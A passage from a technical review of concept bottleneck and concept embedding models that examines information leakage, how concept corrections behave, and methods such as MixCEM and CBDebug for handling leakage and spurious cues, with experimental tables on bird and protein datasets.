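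They did this with two sets of concept labels: the usual species-wide labels, and annotators' labels for each photograph. The table gives species accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Concept labels | Model | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-wide | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| | Scalar CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
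| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| | Scalar CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

The CEM beats the linear probe on its concept scores by 7.2 points with species-wide labels and by 15.3 with labels for each photograph. The linear probe on its vectors closes most or all of that gap. Some of the gap might reflect information that the scores contain in a non-linear form, which a linear probe can't use. But the CEM's own head is also linear, so the vectors at least supply that information in a form that a linear model can use, unlike the scores.

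Rounding the scores to yes or no hardly matters when all images of a species share the same labels. Each species has its own list of labels, so the yes-or-no answers alone can identify it. The CTL would not count this information about the species as leakage, because the answers match the labels. With these labels, a leakage score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model used the wings or beaks in an image.

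With labels for each photograph, the CEM's rounded scores give 38.8 per cent, close to the 37.5 per cent that the best classifier reached from the annotators' own labels. The scalar CBM's rounded scores give 52.1 per cent. The scalar CBM predicts the label from its scores alone, so joint training pushes extra information into them, and here that information even affects whether a score falls above or below 0.5. The CEM can put that information in its vectors instead.

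Saralajew and colleagues then investigated how information about the species gets into concept scores. They built models that compute each score from small patches of the photograph, and fitted probes on the scores. The probe reached 72 per cent accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, and 43, 32 and 16 per cent with patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels. Smaller patches also reduced concept accuracy, from 95.8 to 90.4, 84.0 and 76.2 per cent, so part of the decline comes from poorer recognition of the concepts. The networks also differ in ways other than patch size. Adding a task loss to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but reduced concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent, which is direct evidence that the task loss can make scores represent their concepts less accurately.

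Even with small patches, a concept's score often came from the wrong part of the bird. In the 33-pixel model trained on species-wide labels, the patch with the strongest response was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. Training on labels for each photograph changed the figures to 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, although those for tails and legs stayed below 10 per cent.

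The last test in the audit did include the CEM. The researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, and a user who watched only the scores would have seen almost no reason for these changes. The drop is small partly because a large change in the underlying logit can barely move a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The paper also doesn't report how often blurring a random area changed the species, so the loss of the relevant part may not explain all 19.4 per cent.

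### Information that a model contains but does not use

Leakage scores measure what a representation contains, which can differ from what the head uses. *Measuring What Matters* gives examples in both directions. It calculated the CTL and ICL for four architectures on its synthetic robots, using the concept list that leaves out foot shape. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM, an energy-based model, uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label.

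| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run. The CEM's values are also hard to compare with the scalar CBM's. If they were computed from the CEM's scores, they omit the vectors that its head uses. If they were computed from its vectors, they have the dimension bias that Parisini and colleagues warn about.

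ECBM has almost no leakage by either measure, but this doesn't make it the most interpretable of the four. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image without using its concept predictions, so those predictions don't need to carry extra information about the label. A model that ignored its concepts completely could also score zero. CTL and ICL are therefore informative only if the head has no input besides the concepts.

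Conversely, the CEM's vectors encoded the foot shape of robots with unfamiliar feet, as described earlier, but its head made little use of this. The benchmark measured how much the head's output for one robot type changed between pointy and flat feet. In four training runs, it changed by 7.6 to 13.3 logits for familiar types of foot. For unfamiliar types, it changed by 1.6 or less in three runs and by 7.7 in the fourth. A measure of mutual information would count the foot shape as leakage in all four runs.

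To test whether the models use any extra information they carry, the benchmark replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1, as if a person had entered them. Rounding changes no yes-or-no answer, so a model that relies only on those answers should predict the same label. The scalar CBM, whose head was trained on true concept labels, lost no accuracy. On the robots selected for correction, the CEM lost 16.4 points with foot shape on the concept list and 18.0 without it. ECBM lost 11.2 and 6.0 points in the same two settings, despite its near-zero leakage scores, because any correction makes it predict the label from the concepts instead of the image.

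Leakage is probably not the only reason for the CEM's loss. The procedure selects robots whose predicted label is likely to change if someone corrects a concept, so it favours concepts that the model is unsure about. Rounding a score of 0.55 to 1 removes extra information from the mixed vector, but it also treats an uncertain concept as certain.

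## Whether leakage is a defect

Researchers largely agree that a CEM's vectors carry information about the label that its scores do not show. They disagree about whether this makes the model worse. The answer depends largely on whether a user wants the concepts to explain each prediction or only to offer a way to correct it.

### The case against leakage

The argument that Parisini and colleagues make against CEMs has four steps:

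1. An explanation of a prediction should name what the prediction depends on.
2. A CEM's predictions depend on information that its concept scores do not report.
3. The scores therefore do not explain the predictions.
4. People who are responsible for high-risk decisions need such explanations, so CEMs suit those decisions badly.

The argument starts from Parisini and colleagues' strict definition, under which a CBM is interpretable if a person can trace each output to the values of named concepts and nothing else. There is good support for the claim that CEMs use information their concept scores don't report, since on CUB a linear probe on the scores was 7 to 15 points less accurate than the CEM itself.

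Parisini and colleagues base their argument about high-risk use on the biopsy example, in which the recommendation also depends on hints of metastasis that the clinician cannot see. In a CEM, both the "on" and the "off" vector for tumour grade may contain those hints, so the clinician may be unable to override them. They also cite evidence that leakage makes it easier to attack a model through a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants to change the model's predictions.

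They conclude only that a leaky model "may" be unsafe for critical decisions, and they did not test how clinicians use one. A model without leakage also has risks, because it makes more mistakes when important concepts are missing.

### Attempts to remove the extra information

Scalar CBMs have the same weakness in principle. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss trains a representation to predict its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. The representation could even encode the whole photograph and still predict the concept perfectly.

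Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds a penalty on I(zᵢ; x | cᵢ), the information that a concept's number zᵢ carries about the photograph beyond the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty becomes the squared distance between zᵢ and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to zᵢ. Suppose a model gives "white wings" a value of 3.2 for gulls and 2.8 for terns. The head could use this difference to tell the birds apart, but the penalty pulls both values towards 3 and the noise obscures any difference that remains.

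To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list. They then trained classifiers to predict these properties from either the true concepts alone or the true concepts together with the model's representation. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of the uncertainty about these properties that the representation removed, and the number after it is label accuracy. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and the label is the object's shape.

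| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Scalar CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| CEM | 43.2 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 1.1 / 90.7 |
| MCBM, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
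| MCBM, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

Almudévar and colleagues write that CEMs often retain more of this information than a network without concepts, but the table clearly shows this only for MPI3D and CIFAR-10. The CEM also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, its vectors removed 40.9 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation, which does not affect the label, compared with 20.6 per cent for the scalar CBM and zero for the MCBM.

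Accuracy fell under the strong penalty, which shows how much it had depended on leakage. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the listed concepts carry little information about the object's shape, it fell from 100 per cent to 25 and 30 per cent respectively. On the three photograph datasets, the MCBM scored 2 to 4 points below the scalar CBM. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard this loss as a fault, because the remaining accuracy relies less on hidden information.

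With the weak penalty, the MCBM's representation removed only 2.5 per cent of the uncertainty about the omitted properties on Shapes3D, but this figure understates the leakage. The model's label accuracy was 100 per cent, while two models whose heads receive only yes-or-no concepts reached 29.7 per cent. The MCBM's representation must therefore still have encoded the object's shape, which was the label and not one of the omitted properties.

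*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes a penalty that doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The penalty applies to I(X; C), all the information that the concepts carry about the input, while the rest of the loss rewards information about the label. On CUB, adding it to the IntCEM lowered the Oracle Impurity Score from 8.7 to about 6.1 and raised label accuracy from 75.9 per cent to between 77.3 and 77.8. Even then, the IntCEM had a worse impurity score than an ordinary soft CBM without the penalty, which scored 4.7.

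The difference in accuracy makes sense, because the MCBM penalises everything beyond a concept's own value, including information that helps predict the label. The other method rewards information about the label whether or not the concept accounts for it, so leakage that improves accuracy can remain. It is unclear whether compression produced the gains. Ordinary CBMs sometimes compressed the input more than the penalised versions, and a comparison of six penalty strengths was inconclusive.

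### The case for some leakage

In a June 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmful but isn't always. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts cannot be accurate when some are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage only when it carries information about the label that the listed concepts lack, and sets two further conditions.

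To state them, Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is "benign" if the representation has both of these properties:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the remainders contain everything that the input reveals about the label beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means "all concepts except i". The changeable part of a concept adds as much information about the label to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

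In the three-sign example, where the label is 1 if at least two signs are positive, the two listed signs leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label. A remainder that stores the third sign removes this uncertainty, so sufficiency holds. Localisation is harder to satisfy. Learning the first sign removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the label if one knows only the second sign, but 0.5 bits if one also knows the third. A model that stored all three signs separately and perfectly would therefore miss the equality by 0.19 bits, although it is hard to imagine a better model for this task.

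The XOR model that copies concept 2 into concept 1's vector violates localisation much more. If we already know concept 1's true value, concept 2's true value adds 1 bit of information about the label, but concept 2's vector adds nothing to concept 1's vector, which already determines the label.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, L_int, which is the label loss when all concepts have their true values. If the corrected bottleneck consists of exactly C and R, and the head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

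H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The model cannot change H(Y | C), so it can reduce this loss only by storing more of the missing information in R. The derivation assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training will usually produce localisation anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where a correction inserts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since L_int would not remove the XOR copy.

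The main experiment used CUB with 22 concepts and a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled neurons, a design whose predictions normally don't improve when concepts are corrected. When the hybrid was trained with L_int, its accuracy rose strongly as the program corrected concepts. Before any correction, the hybrid scored 73.3 per cent and an independent CBM scored 47.6 per cent, though their concept AUCs were almost equal at 93.7 and 93.9. Adding L_int to the training of a CEM without RandInt also made it respond to corrections, and training took about 10 per cent longer.

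Training with L_int made even an ordinary network respond to corrections, without any concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 of the network's neurons and replaced their values with true concept labels when computing L_int. The neurons came to predict those concepts with an average AUC of 80.8, which is the best evidence that L_int encourages localisation.

The defence applies only to leakage that survives a correction, which the leakage in a soft CBM does not. On AwA2 with nine concepts, soft CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent CBMs at first but lost accuracy as corrections accumulated. Extra capacity can also lead to memorisation. SUN, a collection of scene photographs, has 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, so Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 per cent of the unlabelled neurons during training to prevent memorisation.

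### What counts as an explanation

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that nobody can test whether leaky models are uninterpretable without a measurable definition of interpretability, and that leaky models can do well on commonly used measures. In one comparison of the five largest weights in the head for each species, the hybrid trained with L_int shared an average of 4.31 with an independent CBM. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with an independent CBM.

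The overlap shows that both heads give the most weight to much the same concepts, but not how much of a prediction comes from those concepts, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's 26-point lead suggests that its unlabelled neurons often determine which species it predicts. The comparison does not transfer directly to a CEM, whose head has 16 weights for each pair of concept and species.

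Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions, so a leaky model would offer an equally partial explanation and better accuracy. But this confuses the true label with the prediction. An incomplete list of concepts may not explain why a bird is a crow, but in a hard CBM it fully explains why the model predicted "crow", because the head received nothing else.

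Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, had already proposed a definition that could make the charge testable. They call a function interpretable to a user if translating its output into her terms always gives the same answer she would work out herself from the input translated into those terms.

A user who sees only a CEM's concept scores can reach a different answer from the model. The model may predict different species for two photographs with identical scores, and no rule based on the scores could reproduce both predictions. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so one could measure it by how often a user's answer matches the model's. By this standard, leakage that changes predictions makes a CEM less interpretable.

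However, interpretability in this sense does not make a model useful. The independent CBM predicts entirely from its displayed scores, but more than half of its predictions on the reduced CUB set are wrong. Leakage is a defect for someone who has to give reasons for a decision, even if it improves accuracy, but someone who mainly wants the right species and occasionally corrects a concept can reasonably accept it.

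### Information about the label and about other concepts

Barbiero and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leakage of extra information about the label can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, provided it is well controlled. But they considered interconcept leakage always undesirable, because a concept's representation then no longer matches its meaning. In their example, a picture of an apple is changed so that the apple is still red but no longer edible, and the representation of "red" should contain no information about that change.

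It makes sense to treat the two differently because a listed concept already has its own place in the bottleneck, so copying it into another concept's vector supplies no missing information. The copy can also conflict with a correction to the concept, as in the XOR model. Copying helps only by making up for the limits of a linear head.

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 conditions are less strict. They allow some traces of other concepts, but not a copy that makes another concept's own representation redundant for predicting the label. The paper states that the unlabelled neurons in its main example, a hybrid, may carry both kinds of leakage. CEMs would have difficulty meeting the stricter 2025 rule, since Parisini and colleagues found no training setting that improved a CEM's concept learning while reducing interconcept leakage.

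### How a correct value can make a prediction worse

A partial correction can do harm even without leakage. Suppose all three signs in the earlier example have concept labels and their true values are (1, 0, 0), so the label is 0. A model predicts (0, 1, 0) for the signs. Its two errors cancel out, and it correctly predicts a label of 0. If a user corrects only the first sign, the head receives (1, 1, 0) and wrongly predicts 1. Correcting the second sign as well makes the prediction right again.

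In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues examined this problem in models with leakage. The team included both Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a co-author of Parisini's critique. They define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average label loss after those corrections and R_∅ is the average loss without any. A correction is harmful if η(S) is positive. By this definition, correcting one sign in the example above is not harmful if the model's errors are unrelated to the signs, because the cases in which it helps outweigh those in which it hurts.

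Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harm. Their example has one listed concept C and one unlisted factor U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model must predict the number Y = C + bU. It stores U scrambled as Z = Ĉ XOR U, where Ĉ is the predicted concept. The head then combines Z with the concept value to recover U.

If b = 3 and C = U = 1, then Y is 4. Suppose the model wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, so Z is 1. The head correctly recovers U = 1 and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, Z does not change, so the head decodes U as 1 XOR 1 = 0. It predicts 1, which is off by 3, so the correction raises the squared error from 1 to 9.

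If the model gets C wrong 5 per cent of the time, correcting C raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.45. Localisation holds exactly in this model, and sufficiency fails by 0.29 bits. With rarer errors and a larger b, the failure of sufficiency can be arbitrarily small while the harm from correcting C is arbitrarily large.

L_int would penalise this model, whose loss is high when C has its true value. But L_int covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept, and a birdwatcher will usually stop after a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss, L_mono. It takes a random set of corrected concepts, adds one more correction and penalises any resulting increase in the label loss. Its gradient does not reach the concept predictions, so training cannot lower the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

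They tested both losses on hybrids trained with 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2 per cent of the orders still raised the loss above its starting value at some point. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4 per cent and reduced the largest partial harm, averaged over models, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent throughout. Harm tended to be greater when the concept set explained less of the label.

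The 91.2 per cent includes any increase in the loss, however small, and the average increases were very small. But an average over photographs can hide large increases on a few of them. On this evidence, leakage is harmless only if the model also handles partial corrections well, which depends as much on the head as on the information in the bottleneck.

The experiments did not include CEMs. A CEM could have the same problem, because a correction leaves the other concepts' vectors unchanged. RandInt may reduce the risk, but it does not penalise a correction for increasing the loss.

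### Leakage poisoning

Leakage that is harmless on ordinary photographs can become harmful on unusual ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed this in 2025 by corrupting random pixels in test images with "salt and pepper" noise. A person can often still recognise the concepts in such an image and correct the model's scores.

As the team corrected more concepts, a scalar CBM's accuracy on noisy images converged with its accuracy on clean ones. The CEM was still much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones after the team had corrected every concept, because both its "on" and "off" vectors came from the noisy pixels. In a two-dimensional plot, the bottlenecks of clean and noisy images formed separate groups before and after the corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

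They propose two requirements that are hard to meet together. One is completeness-agnosticism, which means that a model trained on any set of concepts should make about the same predictions as one trained on a complete set. This requires information to bypass the listed concepts.

Bounded intervenability requires that, for any kind of test image and any set S of corrected concepts, a model be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only the values of S in the original data. In the three-sign example, a classifier that uses the two listed signs is right 75 per cent of the time. A model should therefore be at least 75 per cent accurate after a user corrects both signs, even if the input is so noisy that it provides no other information. A CEM can fall below this minimum because the corrupted information remains in its vectors.

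### MixCEM: limiting leakage when the model is unsure

MixCEM tries to meet both requirements by dividing each vector into two parts. Each concept has a global "on" vector and a global "off" vector, which are the same for every photograph. The network also computes a residual for each of them from the photograph. With gᵢ⁺ and gᵢ⁻ as the global vectors and rᵢ⁺(x) and rᵢ⁻(x) as the residuals, the model computes

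onᵢ = gᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ))·rᵢ⁺(x)

offᵢ = gᵢ⁻ + (1 − H(pᵢ))·rᵢ⁻(x).

It then mixes the two according to the score, as a CEM does. H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the concept score in bits, −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ). It is 1 when the score is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. The team chose entropy as a warning sign because concept scores were much less certain on noisy images.

At a score of 0.5, the factor 1 − H(pᵢ) is 0, so only the global vectors remain. At 0.9, the entropy is about 0.47 and the model keeps 53 per cent of the residual. At 0.99, it keeps 92 per cent. If the global "on" vector is (2, 0) and its residual is (1, 1), the combined "on" vector is (2, 0) at a score of 0.5 and (2.53, 0.53) at 0.9.

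A correction changes the score only in the mixing step. The model's original uncertainty still sets the scale of the residual. If the entropy formula also used the corrected score, every correction would restore the whole residual, including on the noisy images where the residual does the most harm.

Besides the usual label and concept losses, the training loss includes the label error when the head receives only the global vectors, selected by the true concept values. The head therefore learns to predict the label without any information from the photograph beyond the concepts. Training also applies RandInt and removes random residuals. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 random removals. A calibration step after training adjusts the concept scores so that they better reflect how often the model is right.

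On clean images, MixCEM is about as accurate as a CEM. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points on both versions of CUB. MixCEM is 0.7 points ahead on CelebA and 1.1 to 1.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 and both versions of AwA2. Its concept AUC is 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than the CEM's on all six datasets.

The gains appear when someone corrects concepts on noisy images. With up to 10 per cent noise, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was higher than the CEM's on every dataset, by up to about 48 per cent on AwA2 with nine concepts. Among models designed for incomplete concept sets, only MixCEM usually stayed near or above the minimum set by bounded intervenability. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of corrections on CelebA, where the researchers blame noisy concept labels. They found similar advantages with blurred, shrunken and distorted images. MixCEM also performed better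 with misleading backgrounds when concepts were missing.

Without corrections, noise remains a serious problem. On CUB with 22 concepts, MixCEM scored 74.5 per cent on clean images but 29.7 per cent with 5 per cent noise. The CEM scored 24.1 per cent on the same noisy images.

The global vectors may matter more than the gating. MixCEM still responded well to corrections when the researchers removed the concept loss, as long as they kept the loss on the global vectors. RandInt also made much less difference in MixCEM than in a CEM. These results fit the later ones with L_int, which also trains the head to predict well from true concept values.

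MixCEM reduces the risk of misleading information, but the objection that the scores fail to explain the predictions still applies. On a clear photograph most scores are close to 0 or 1, so almost the whole residual reaches the head. The gate can also keep a corrupted residual when a concept's score in a noisy image is wrong but close to 0 or 1, or discard useful information when the score in a clean image is uncertain.

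Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM can fail in two ways. If an image is too distorted for an expert to recognise a concept, she cannot correct the model's prediction of that concept, and MixCEM may not block all the misleading information. When the concept set is incomplete, corrections do not always bring accuracy back to its level on clean images, because the global vectors cannot replace the information that the missing concepts would have supplied.

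## Finding and removing errors and biases

An intervention repairs only one prediction, so if a model keeps mistaking gulls for crows, somebody has to find the cause and change the model itself. Advocates of concept-based methods often say that named concepts make this easier. Gupta and Narayanan (2024) write in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* that concept-based explanations help people detect biases and spurious correlations, which are links between a cue and a label that hold in the training data but not in general.

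In this section, debugging means tracing an error to a wrong concept score or to a wrong use of a correct one. Debiasing means stopping a model from relying on a cue that only happens to match the label. The two often coincide, but Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that an expert may want to keep a spurious cue that she knows will work in practice, or remove a genuine one to see what the model would use instead.

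### Debugging and debiasing on one photograph

Suppose a scalar CBM classifies a photograph of a gull as a crow. The gull's wings are in shadow, and the model gives "white wings" a score of 0.1. When an expert sets the score to 1, the prediction changes to "gull". She has traced the error to the encoder, which probably needs more training photographs of birds in shade.

Now suppose that the scores are right. "White wings" has a score of 0.9, and a further concept, "water in the background", has a score of 0. To choose between the two birds, the head computes

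2 × (white wings) + 4 × (water) − 3

and predicts a gull if the result is positive. For this photograph the result is 1.8 + 0 − 3 = −1.2, so the model predicts a crow. The same gull over the sea would get 2.8. A crow over the sea, with a score of 0.1 for white wings, would get 1.2, and the model would call it a gull. The error is in the head, which gives water twice the weight of white wings, presumably because most gulls in the training data were near water.

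The expert can't fix this with a truthful intervention, because the model would give the right label only if told that the lawn is water. Setting the weight for water to zero doesn't work either, because the result would be at most 2 − 3 = −1 and the model would classify every bird as a crow. The head needs new weights, such as those in 4 × (white wings) − 2, and it has to learn them from data in which water no longer predicts the species.

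### What has to hold for the names to help

The expert could find this bias because three things were true:

- The misleading cue had a name on the concept list.
- The head used only the named concepts.
- She could recognise the bad weight and change it.

Whether the cue has a named concept depends more on the dataset than on the architecture. All 112 concepts in CUB describe the bird, so none covers the background. AwA2 has a concept for water, but the nine-concept version that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used in 2025 happened to keep "plains" and drop "water". Even the full list is of limited use here, because AwA2 labels each species rather than each photograph. A seal on a beach gets the same water label as a seal in the sea, so the "water" score may not reflect what is in the picture.

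CEMs do worst on the requirement that the head use only the named concepts. The researcher De Santis told MIT News in March 2026 that a model built on concepts "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". Scalar CBMs can also fail this requirement, through leakage in their scores, but a CEM's vectors can carry much more unnamed information.

The gull shows what this does to debugging. Take a CEM that has no concept for water. Let a be 1 if the photograph shows water and 0 if it doesn't, and let the vectors for "white wings" be

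on = (1, a) and off = (0, a).

At a score of 0.9, the mixed vector is (0.9, a). If the head gives the two coordinates weights of 2 and 4 and subtracts 3, this CEM makes the same predictions as the biased scalar model. But its user sees only the score for white wings, which is a correct 0.9 both on the lawn and at sea. She may conclude that the head handles white wings wrongly, when the fault is that it also uses the background. If she sets the score to 1, the head's output on the lawn is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, so the CEM still predicts a crow.

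An expert can get some warning of this by multiplying a concept's vector by the head's weights, which gives the concept's contribution to a prediction. Here the contribution is 1.8 on the lawn and 5.8 at sea. A large difference between photographs with the same score means that the vector carries something besides the score. But she can't tell from the difference what that is, and the repair is harder than in a scalar CBM. In this example she could set the second weight to zero and retrain. A real CEM for birds has 16 coordinates per concept and may spread the background over all of them, in which case setting all 16 weights to zero would also remove the information about the wings.

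### Removing a concept and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra developed a method for cases where an expert can name the misleading cue. They tested it on two kinds of model, neither of them a CEM. PIP-Net learns its own concepts as recurring image patches, and a user works out what each one means by looking at examples. Post-hoc CBM uses a vision-language model to score a photograph against phrases such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". They chose models that don't need concept labels because labels for a misleading cue may not be available.

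In the removal step, a user marks the concepts that should not affect the label, and the program deletes them. There are two reasons why this may not be enough. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted ones, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it never learnt to use better ones, as with the gull. The retraining step, called CBDebug, therefore converts the user's marks into weights on the training photographs:

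1. The original encoder scores every training photograph for the marked concepts. These scores take the place of hand-made labels for the bad cue.
2. The program makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, so that the cue and the label are unrelated. A small classifier learns to estimate η, the probability that a given pair of label and cue scores comes from the shuffled copy. The photograph's weight is u = η/(1 − η).
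3. The program alters some photographs, choosing mostly those with low weights, by mixing in images of a marked concept. It might add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. The class label stays the same.

The model then trains further on the altered and weighted photographs.

Suppose half the training photographs show gulls and half show crows, with 90 per cent of the gulls over water and 90 per cent of the crows over land. Gulls over water make up 45 per cent of the real data but 25 per cent of the shuffled copy, so η is 25/70 and u is about 0.56. Gulls over land make up 5 per cent of the real data and 25 per cent of the copy, so η is 25/30 and u is 5. After weighting, all four combinations of bird and background count equally, and water no longer predicts the species. But each rare photograph counts nine times as much as a common one, and large weights on a few photographs can make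 training unstable, which is why there is a third step.

Six people marked concepts for each model on two datasets with known misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. MetaShift has a similar bias. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and cue (such as waterbirds on land) where the model is least accurate.

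| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removing concepts alone helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this is because Post-hoc CBM had only about 10 to 30 concepts, against 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and had relied little on the useful ones. Ordinary retraining on the biased data brought the shortcut back. After users had removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the five most important concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

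CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by 5 to 26 points. The largest gain, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is the least certain because the results had a standard deviation of about 16 points. A worst-group accuracy of 51.9 per cent is also no better than guessing between two classes.

A language model could do the marking about as well as the six people. With its feedback, the worst-group accuracy of Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds was 58.3 per cent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. Some loss of average accuracy is to be expected, because a cue that matches the label in most test images helps on those images.

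After CBDebug, the most important concepts for waterbirds included "orange wings" and "orange eyes". Enouen and Galhotra regard these as more robust than backgrounds because they describe birds. But an ornithologist would be unlikely to accept orange eyes as a sign of a waterbird, so she would have to inspect the new concepts and perhaps start again.

For a CEM, the removal step looks unpromising. Deleting "water" would mean zeroing all the head's weights for that concept, and the vectors of other concepts could still carry the same information. Reweighting should transfer better, because it changes the training data and so affects all the head's inputs, named or not. It would need a score for the bad cue in each photograph. The CEM could supply that score only if somebody had added the cue to its concept list, with labels for individual photographs, but a separate model could also supply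 it.

### Weights that show what a model cannot control

An expert can also look for faults in the head before they cause errors. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. The models' bottleneck has 718 concepts, including electric charge and aromaticity, which depends on how many amino acids have a certain ring-shaped structure. Each concept has a vector that is the same for every protein, and the model only multiplies it by the predicted concept value, so the design is not a CEM.

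The head is a single linear layer, so a biochemist can check its weights against known biochemistry. In a working model, the three aromatic amino acids had high weights for aromaticity, and acidic amino acids had negative weights for charge, as expected.

Ismail and colleagues deliberately broke a small version of the model to test whether the fault would show in the weights. They changed the scaling of the aromaticity values so that the concept became very hard to learn. The weights from aromaticity to every amino acid were then close to zero, and the team concluded that the model could not control this property. They confirmed this in an experiment, where changing the concept value did not change the aromaticity of the proteins the model produced.

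The team planted this fault themselves, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often such an inspection would find an unknown one. The model may also still use aromaticity despite the near-zero weights, because its head has a second input without named concepts. A training loss is meant to keep concept information out of this input, but Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some can remain.

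The same inspection would give less information about a CEM. If all the head's weights for a concept are zero, correcting that concept has no effect, as in the protein model. But the predictions may still depend on the concept through another vector, as they do in the XOR model. Large weights don't guarantee that a correction will have much effect, because the concept's "on" and "off" vectors may be nearly equal. When auditing a CEM, it would be better to compute how much a correction changes each species' sum across many photographs than to read the weights alone.

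### Why a car stopped near a cyclist

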